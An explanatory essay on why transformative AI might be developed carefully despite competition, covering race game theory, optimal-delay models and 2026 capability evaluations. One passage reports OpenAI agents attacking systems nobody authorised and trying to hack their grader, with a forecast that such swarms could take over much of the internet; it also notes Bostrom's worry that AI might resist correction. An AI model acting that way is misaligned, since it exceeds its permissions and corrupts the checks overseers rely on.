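# Arguments for developing transformative AI carefully despite competitive pressure

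## What transformative AI is and why competition bears on its safety

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and they compete for customers, staff and investment. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, compete for the military and economic advantages it might bring. Some researchers, officials and company founders argue that the technology matters so much that its developers should take the time to make it safe even when their rivals do not. Others reply that slowing down would only let a less careful developer build it first.

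### What "transformative" means

The definition goes back to a grantmaker. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining why the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a priority. He asked which developments in history had mattered most, settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large. He added three tests, and thought that a system meeting any one of them would quite likely qualify:

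- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI could itself become the main driver of the transition.

Transformative AI need not resemble a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the human one in nearly every field. A system that excelled at chemistry but was useless for anything else would be neither, yet it could still be transformative. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition of transformative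 AI misunderstood it.

Everyday talk of AI "transforming" banking or medicine refers to a much smaller change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tried to distinguish the different senses of the word by looking at earlier inventions. Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies because they began with much room for improvement, spread into many uses and raised productivity in industries far from their own. AI would have a similar economic effect if it became a cheap input to most work. Its effect might be larger because, unlike electricity, it could do a scientist's job and so bring forward other inventions, including better AI.

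Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy, although, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, few people count them as a general-purpose technology. The argument for AI's strategic importance is similar. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* lists autonomous weapons, cyberweapons, nuclear command and intelligence gathering among AI's military uses, and adds that many politicians and defence planners in Washington and Beijing expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the world. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also worries about how AI could be used domestically. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that a surveillance system could infer the private details of every citizen's life.

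Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat practical irreversibility as the core of what "transformative" means. They call a change practically irreversible when no group could undo it, however motivated and well supplied. Electricity and nuclear weapons are examples, since nobody could now take them back. Much of the case for developing transformative AI carefully depends on this irreversibility, because trial and error works badly when errors are permanent.

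### Where AI stood in late 2026

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability any model has reached. Two measurements from late 2026 illustrate what such models can do.

British government testers spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI models' hacking ability, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.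 A member of the public using the released product would not get the same results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. Competition also already limits what the public can learn about the pace of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted the majority of the most informative evidence because it might help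 other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check most of the estimate.

Progress is also uneven. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's figures with data from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete four times out of five, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw. AI that speeds up research clearly exists, but these results give little sign of AI that can run a research programme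 by itself.

### Alignment, misuse and the price of safety

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system on examples and cannot directly read what it has learned. In an example from *A Race to Extinction*, a system trained to pick strawberries may have learned to pick the nearest red object instead, and nobody will notice until it encounters a red pepper. Such errors become harder to catch as systems become more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares people supervising a system more competent than they are to a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

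Misuse is a separate danger, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. Amodei thinks the cyber risk is already present and biological risks may soon follow. A perfectly obedient model would make misuse worse, so safety work also includes testing for dangerous abilities, training models to refuse some requests, and protecting the models from theft.

The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, a developer might spend a month testing a system before release, or lose revenue because its model turns away some paying customers whose requests look dangerous.

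The delay from careful development would matter most under recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages. A better model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort yields a better model. The loop could stall at the second stage because experiments need computing power, which extra labour can replace only up to a point. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of that bottleneck but leaves room for one later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

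The value of a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, depends on who is right. In most industries a three-month lead is worth little. But if the loop is strong, the leader's AI could stretch three months into a gap that nobody closes. Being first would then be worth far more, and the leader would give up more with each week it spent on safety work.

### From Bostrom to the Asilomar principles

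In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system with badly chosen goals might resist correction, and that the first project to build superintelligence could gain an advantage no rival would overcome. Together, these claims make competition a hazard, because a project that fears being overtaken has a reason to skimp on safety. Bostrom recommended that projects collaborate and commit to developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

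Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) made the idea a professional norm, at least on paper. The principles came out of a conference at Asilomar in California. Under the fifth of the 23, "race avoidance", teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The twenty-second calls for strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and the last closely follows Bostrom's point about benefiting all humanity. The list has 5,720 signatures, at least 1,200 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

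The principle has no means of enforcement. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), Susan Craw, a professor of AI, said that cooperation would be hard to police except through people accepting the principle. In the same article, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explained that teams are tempted to cut corners because doing so makes a gain for themselves more likely, though it also makes harm to everyone more likely.

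### Why two developers may both cut safety work

A small example with invented numbers makes Greene's point precise. Suppose developers A and B are in a race, a contest in which being first or ahead is worth enough to tempt rivals to cut safety work for speed. The winner gets a prize worth 10. If both do their safety work, or both cut it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts it, that one is certain to win. The winner can cause a disaster only if it cut its safety work, in which case the probability is 20%. In a disaster, each developer loses 20, regardless of which one caused it. A developer's expected payoff is therefore its chance of winning times 10, minus the chance of disaster times 20.

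| | B keeps up safety work | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps up safety work** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −4, B: 6 |
| **A cuts safety work** | A: 6, B: −4 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 6 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets −4 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both cut corners and get 1, though both could have had 5 by being careful. The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma: cutting corners alone is best (6), followed by mutual care (5), mutual corner-cutting (1), and being careful alone (−4).

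Now suppose the disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 30. If both are careful, each still gets 5. If only one cuts, it gets 4 and the careful one gets −6. If both cut, each gets −1. A now does best by being careful if B is careful and cutting if B cuts. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both are careful and one where both cut, and the first is much better for both developers.

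The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the expected loss from disaster exceeds half the prize. Cutting safety always adds half the prize, 5, to a developer's expected winnings. If the rival is careful, cutting also creates a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 4 in the first version and 6 in the second. If the rival has already cut safety, cutting adds no new risk, because the rival would otherwise win and its unsafe system would be used.

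Even then, each side needs some trust in the other. In the second version, A should be careful only if it is more than 83% confident that B will be careful, because that probability multiplied by 6 must exceed 5. If each side would lose 100 in the disaster, confidence of just over 25% would be enough.

In a coordination game, inspections or credible promises may be enough to sustain a pact, since neither side wants to break it if the other keeps it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the pact, so something such as a law, liability for damage, or customers who prefer safer products has to change the payoffs. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE told Conn that safety standards help companies build trust and better products. Where this is true, the safety tax shrinks and may even become a profit. People in the field call it a race to the bottom when competition pushes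 every developer to do less safety work, and a race to the top when one developer's safety practices push others to match them.

Two developers can also disagree about which game they are in. One that thinks disaster is unlikely will see a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a coordination game, and will cut corners on safety. Real races also involve more than two developers, with some further ahead than others, and formal race models are meant to capture these features.

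### The argument for care and two objections to it

The argument for care has six premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may become transformative, perhaps within years.
2. Developers do not yet know how to make very capable systems reliably safe from misalignment and misuse.
3. A failure in such a system could do catastrophic harm that nobody can reverse.
4. Safety work lowers this risk, and it takes time.
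5. Up to some point, the reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits that the delay postpones.
6. Competition rewards developers who take less time than that.
7. Developers should therefore take more care than competition rewards, and should look for ways to get their rivals to do the same.

One way to act on the conclusion is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

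Anthropic, whose founders started the company partly out of this worry, asserted the first two premises in 2023 while conceding that its whole picture of rapid progress might be wrong. Its account also shows how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. It considers a world in which existing safety methods largely suffice, one in which safety takes a large but feasible effort, and one in which nobody can make a far more capable system safe. The argument for building carefully is strongest in the second world. Extra time would help little in the first, and no feasible amount would be enough in the third, where the right course is not to build such systems at all.

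The commercial objection is that if a company slows down, it will lose its market to faster rivals. Conn quotes Elon Musk as saying that such rivals "will crush you". The national objection is that if one country slows down, another will reach transformative AI first and gain the resulting military and economic advantage.

A person can accept all six premises and still raise either objection. Both amount to the claim that one developer's care does no good while others race, which corresponds in the table to the −4 that A gets for being careful alone. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom *A Race to Extinction* quotes, replies that AI endangers the winners of a race as well as the losers. If Scharre is right and both sides believe it, the disaster term is large and two careful rivals have good reason to stay careful. His reply is weaker for a country whose rival has already cut its safety work,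 because in the example that country still does better by cutting too, however large the disaster.

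## How fast to build if there were no rivals

If only one organisation in the world could build transformative AI, nobody could steal its work, and it cared about everyone the technology would affect, it would still have to decide how fast to go. Competition would do no harm by hurrying developers if the organisation's best choice were to build at full speed. If a slower pace were better, we could use that pace as a standard for judging how rivals affect each other's speed.

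### Why a lone developer might wait

A developer that launches a system and then learns it is dangerous may be unable to undo the harm, whereas waiting a year to learn that it was safe all along loses just that year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". Even a developer with no special fear of risk should accept some delay for this benefit, but only if waiting could bring information that changes the decision. Otherwise, it might as well decide today whether to build the system or give it up for good.

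Evidence of risk can come from tests, from accidents with weaker systems, or from watching how people use them. Institutions then need time to act on it. Amodei points out that four years ago AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A government can easily take that long to pass one major law and put it into force. Legal scholars call this lag the "pacing problem". Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government that acts early may write bad rules, while one that acts late may find that it can no longer change much. They want governments to build up their expertise and powers now. Slower AI progress would give governments more time to do so, though some would just put the work off for longer.

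The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. This is a good argument against delay when the company could pay for the harm, but not when a catastrophe would cost more than the company owns or leave nobody to sue. The case for waiting therefore rests mainly on the largest and least reversible harms.

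### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might save many of them. Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A one-year delay would lead to fewer extra deaths than the roughly 62 million that occur each year, because even a perfect medical AI would not end death on the day of its release. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But if AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and a delay pushed every treatment back by a year, about 31 million more people would still die.

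The harm from delay also depends on which AI the developer delays. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from specialised systems and from general ones that stay below superhuman ability. He would cap the computing power used to train and run a single model, and let work below the cap continue. If he is right about medicine, far fewer people would die because of a pause at the frontier. But someone who thinks only a superhuman AI researcher could solve ageing will not accept that conclusion.

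### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh safety against the benefits lost to delay. Suppose that successful AI would bring benefits until a fixed date 50 years from now, that a catastrophe would forfeit all of them, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the developer launches today. Launching today then gives an expected 45 years of benefit (90% of 50). Launching next year leaves only 49 years of possible benefit, so the chance of success must rise to 45/49, or about 91.8%, to match those 45 years. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to below about 8.2%, a drop of roughly two percentage points.

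If p is the chance of catastrophe and B is the number of years of benefit, a one-year delay is justified when it lowers p by at least (1 − p)/(B − 1).

| Years of benefit | Chance of catastrophe today | Cut needed to justify one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 10% | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 10% | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 point |
| 50 | 2% | 2.0 points (the whole risk) |
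| 50 | 1% | 2.0 points (impossible) |

Waiting is more attractive when more years of benefit are at stake, because a year's delay loses one year however many there are, while a catastrophe loses them all. With 50 years at stake, a risk of catastrophe below 2% never justifies a year's delay, because even eliminating the risk would save less than one year of benefit in expectation.

This version assumes that a catastrophe only cancels the benefits of AI. If it also killed people who would otherwise have lived ordinary lives, and those lives were worth another 50 years on the same scale, the cut in risk needed to justify waiting would halve to 0.9 percentage points. If the total loss included future generations and came to 10,000 years, the cut needed would be 0.009 percentage points, and almost any useful safety work would justify waiting.

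The developer also has to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose safety work removes 30% of the remaining risk each year, so that the risk falls from 10% to 7%, then 4.9%, then 3.4%. The first two years of delay are worthwhile because they remove 3 and 2.1 percentage points of risk, but the third removes only about 1.5, which doesn't justify another year's wait. Each year of safety work removes less risk because less remains, while the loss from a year's delay stays much the same.

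### Waiting for evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) combines irreversible harm and learning in one economic model. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In the paper's numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it comes at a random time, after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers their estimate, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. When a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and half of those sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after everyone could see that they harmed learning.

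A planner who counts everybody's gains and losses should move a sector to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the belief that a disaster is coming (μ) by the rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector gets stuck (η). The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage (δ) exceeds the output of the new one. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g converts a loss that grows every year into a single sum in today's money.

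The planner should therefore introduce the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and in the most dangerous sectors only after many years without one. In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. The last sector switches to the new technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

Faster progress should thus mean slower adoption, because the damage a technology can do grows with its power. A planner who expects enormous benefits later also loses little by waiting a short time for them. But the size of the effect depends on the narrow gap between the discount rate and the rate at which losses grow. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year is worth 71 in today's money if it grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The wait is also long partly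 because the two technologies start out equally good, so the new one at first offers almost no gain to offset the danger. And when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts for AI.

The model also describes the spread of an existing technology, while an AI company has to decide whether to build the next one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They suggest that if people instead learn about the danger mainly by using the technology, trying it in a few sectors might be worthwhile, because restricting its use would also delay the evidence.

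Their model has one company per sector and no race between companies, yet each company adopts the technology too early because it counts only the damage it would suffer itself. A company without rivals would therefore still go too fast unless it had to pay for the harm it might do to others. A tax set separately for each sector could make it pay. Regulators who know too little to set such taxes could instead ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looked low.

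### How much risk economic growth is worth

Acemoglu and Lensman treat an extra dollar as equally valuable to the rich and the poor. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, drops that assumption and makes the disaster human extinction. In his first model, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The society should carry on until

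v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so v is now about 6.

If the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with γ. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When γ is 1, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction by then is 33%. When γ is 2, consumption only has to rise 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly chance is 2%, g/δ is only 5, and the society should never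 switch the AI on. Jones made up both percentages, so the main lesson is that the answer depends heavily on a difference nobody can measure.

His second model treats AI as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or AI brings permanent benefits. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on what those benefits are.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
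|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can make people only so well off, so even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only a few per cent unless γ is very close to 1. Longer life has no such limit in the model. Better medicine adds years of life, which can directly make up for the years that extinction would take away. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from about 5% to 29%.

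Jones leaves out safety work that would lower the risk over time, so his answers concern whether to use AI, not when. He says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before doing his calculation. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* to allow for pauses. In 2025 he found that his code had settled too early on local optima. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

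### When longer lives are part of the prize

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried mainly about humanity's long-term survival, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that the average person has another 40 years to live without superintelligence, but could live about 1,400 years if it led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

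He then lets the developer wait while safety work reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the chance of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

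Under the formula, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than that year's deaths take away. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, waiting breaks even when a year of work cuts that chance by 2.2 percentage points. This is close to the 1.8 points in the invented example because losing one person in 40 each year is about as bad as losing one year of benefit in 50. The next table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

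| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety barely improves.

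Bostrom doubts that safety work would proceed at a constant pace. Until the dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which findings will apply to it. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it for safety research. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and pausing briefly before its full release, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

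A delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than the young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about poor people, for whom higher consumption is worth a bigger risk. So a developer who gave extra weight to the worst off would tend to launch earlier.

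In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper on LessWrong, objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only the living as a complete moral view, but wanted to see what follows from it. He added that concern for one's children is a reason for delay, while concern for one's ageing parents is a reason for haste.

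Other readers pointed to outcomes the calculation leaves out. A badly aligned AI, or a well-aligned one in the hands of a tyrant, might make life worse than death for many people. That would lower the acceptable risk, because failure would be worse than the loss of 40 years that Bostrom assumes. Medical research might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, but thinks progress in anti-ageing medicine has been slow so far.

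### Where the answers part ways

The acceptable risk depends most on whether AI would greatly lengthen lives. In one of Jones's examples, which has no discounting, AI doubles everyone's lifespan from 100 to 200 years and the acceptable risk is 50%. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same calculation with 40 and 1,400 years in place of 100 and 200. Most of the difference between Jones's 5% and Bostrom's 97% therefore comes from a disagreement about how far medicine could extend life, and a reader who doubts the 1,400 years has reason to set aside the 97%.

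Risk aversion matters greatly in Jones's analysis and much less in Bostrom's. Jones applies it to consumption, where economists have long debated how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. Bostrom applies mild risk aversion (γ = 0.26) to years of healthy life. He took the figure from health economics, which studies people choosing between lives of normal length, so nobody knows whether it holds for someone offered a thousand extra years.

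Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, can favor either waiting or launching sooner. In Bostrom's basic model, a developer facing a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year should launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, it should wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for little. If life after success would also be twice as good, it should again launch at once. In Jones's model, the direction of the effect depends on whether AI improves health. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

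Counting future people changes the case for waiting. If the goal is the survival of humanity, ordinary deaths during a delay, terrible as they are, no longer decide the matter. The main danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total danger when the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks to human survival. Suppose those other risks come to 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and the risk from AI is 10%. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by just 0.09 percentage points, compared with 2.2 when only the living count. Even on this view, some risk can be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational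 gamble for humanity.

Of these assumptions, the speed of safety work is the one developers can control most. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice at a 10% risk is to launch immediately if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and to wait about 19 months if it removes half. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern it. If so, a delay helps only through the safety work the developer does during it.

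### Whether catastrophe is likely enough to matter

These calculations assume a chance of catastrophe worth reducing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but stayed under human control. They divide AI development into inventing methods, building products and getting people to use them, and expect the last step to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it.

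Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous AI system would get much power. They argue that a business would trust a system with important decisions only after it had handled minor ones well, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. They take misuse seriously, but would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI development. If they are right and the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, no one-year delay would be worthwhile in the break-even example with 50 years of benefit.

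One answer is that AI companies do not wait decades to adopt their own models. METR tentatively found that AI help had sped up research at Anthropic, which was using models it had built itself. Attackers do not have to wait for society to reorganise either, since a model that can break into a well-defended network is useful to criminals as soon as they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will have the same tools. But defenders have to find and fix their weak points before attackers use them, which is a reason to give them some time.

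Amodei describes a 2026 incident that also counts against the idea that AI systems earn power only gradually. A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little economic damage and hurt nobody, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that failures will appear while they are still small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet, but the incident alone does not establish that forecast.

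If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, AI is less dangerous and a delay also does less harm than Bostrom supposes. Hospitals and businesses that need decades to make use of today's models would lose little if the next model came a year late. Their argument is a stronger objection to very long delays than to a few extra months of testing.

Part of the dispute is about how likely a loss of control is. Some people reject restraint because they find the danger far-fetched. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests asking them what evidence would change their minds and what they would then favour. For Narayanan and Kapoor, that evidence ought to include a capable agent that behaved well in many small jobs and then badly in a large one.

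### What the extra time would be used for

When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense and asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a serious degree. He writes that studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment succeeds and fails. He also thinks that if developers had an extra year or two to spend on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability, it could greatly reduce the risk.

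In Bostrom's terms, Amodei is claiming that safety work used to reduce risk slowly and now reduces it quickly. If the risk is 20% and safety work removes 1% of what remains each year, waiting is pointless. If it removes 50% to 90% a year, the best delay is between 1.3 and 2.6 years, close to the year or two that Amodei has in mind. His change of mind is therefore consistent, but whether it is right depends on how quickly safety work now reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

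The 2026 incident supports part of the claim. Researchers can now study agents that pursue a goal together, attack targets without permission and try to cheat their graders, and can check whether a new training method makes such behaviour rarer. They could not have done this in 2023, however much extra time they had, because those agents did not exist yet.

Amodei's judgement of 2023 is less well supported. Work on weak systems had carried over to stronger ones before. In 2017 he helped develop a method of training AI from people's judgements, using simulated robots and video games, and companies later used it to train chatbots. He also says that more time would let the public debate how to use AI, a reason that already applied in 2023. A pause then would have given lawmakers and outside testers more time to prepare. But Bostrom warns that if people see an early pause achieve nothing, they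 may refuse a later one that would help.

Critics of Amodei's recent essays doubt that a year or two is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, and that the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI are vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's position also fits Bostrom's formula if, for example, the risk is 80% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes the best delay almost 14 years.

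Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, in June about the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence, which are broadly alike. Irving thinks the plans could work but says nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If the failures that matter appear only after that shift, researchers can't observe them in today's models.

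Bostrom suggests that a developer who doesn't know the rate of progress in advance could let test results determine the length of the pause, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In his version, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90%. Such tests would expose a very dangerous system fairly quickly, but they would rarely show whether another year had reduced the risk from 10% to 8%, the size of improvement that decides the break-even example.

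## Models of what rivals do to safety

A developer deciding how long to wait also has to consider that a less careful rival may finish first. The payoff table for developers A and B reduced this to a choice between keeping up safety work and cutting it. Economists and political scientists have built models in which developers choose how much safety to give up, have varying amounts of information about one another, and react to what the others do. The modelers had to assume the chance of disaster, so their models can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, but they can show which features of a race increase the danger.

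### How much safety a team gives up

Many later papers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

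A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then face the same choice and pick the same safety s, so each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

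- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice, so the gain equals the loss. This gives

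s = μ/(ne),

or complete safety if μ/(ne) is more than 1.

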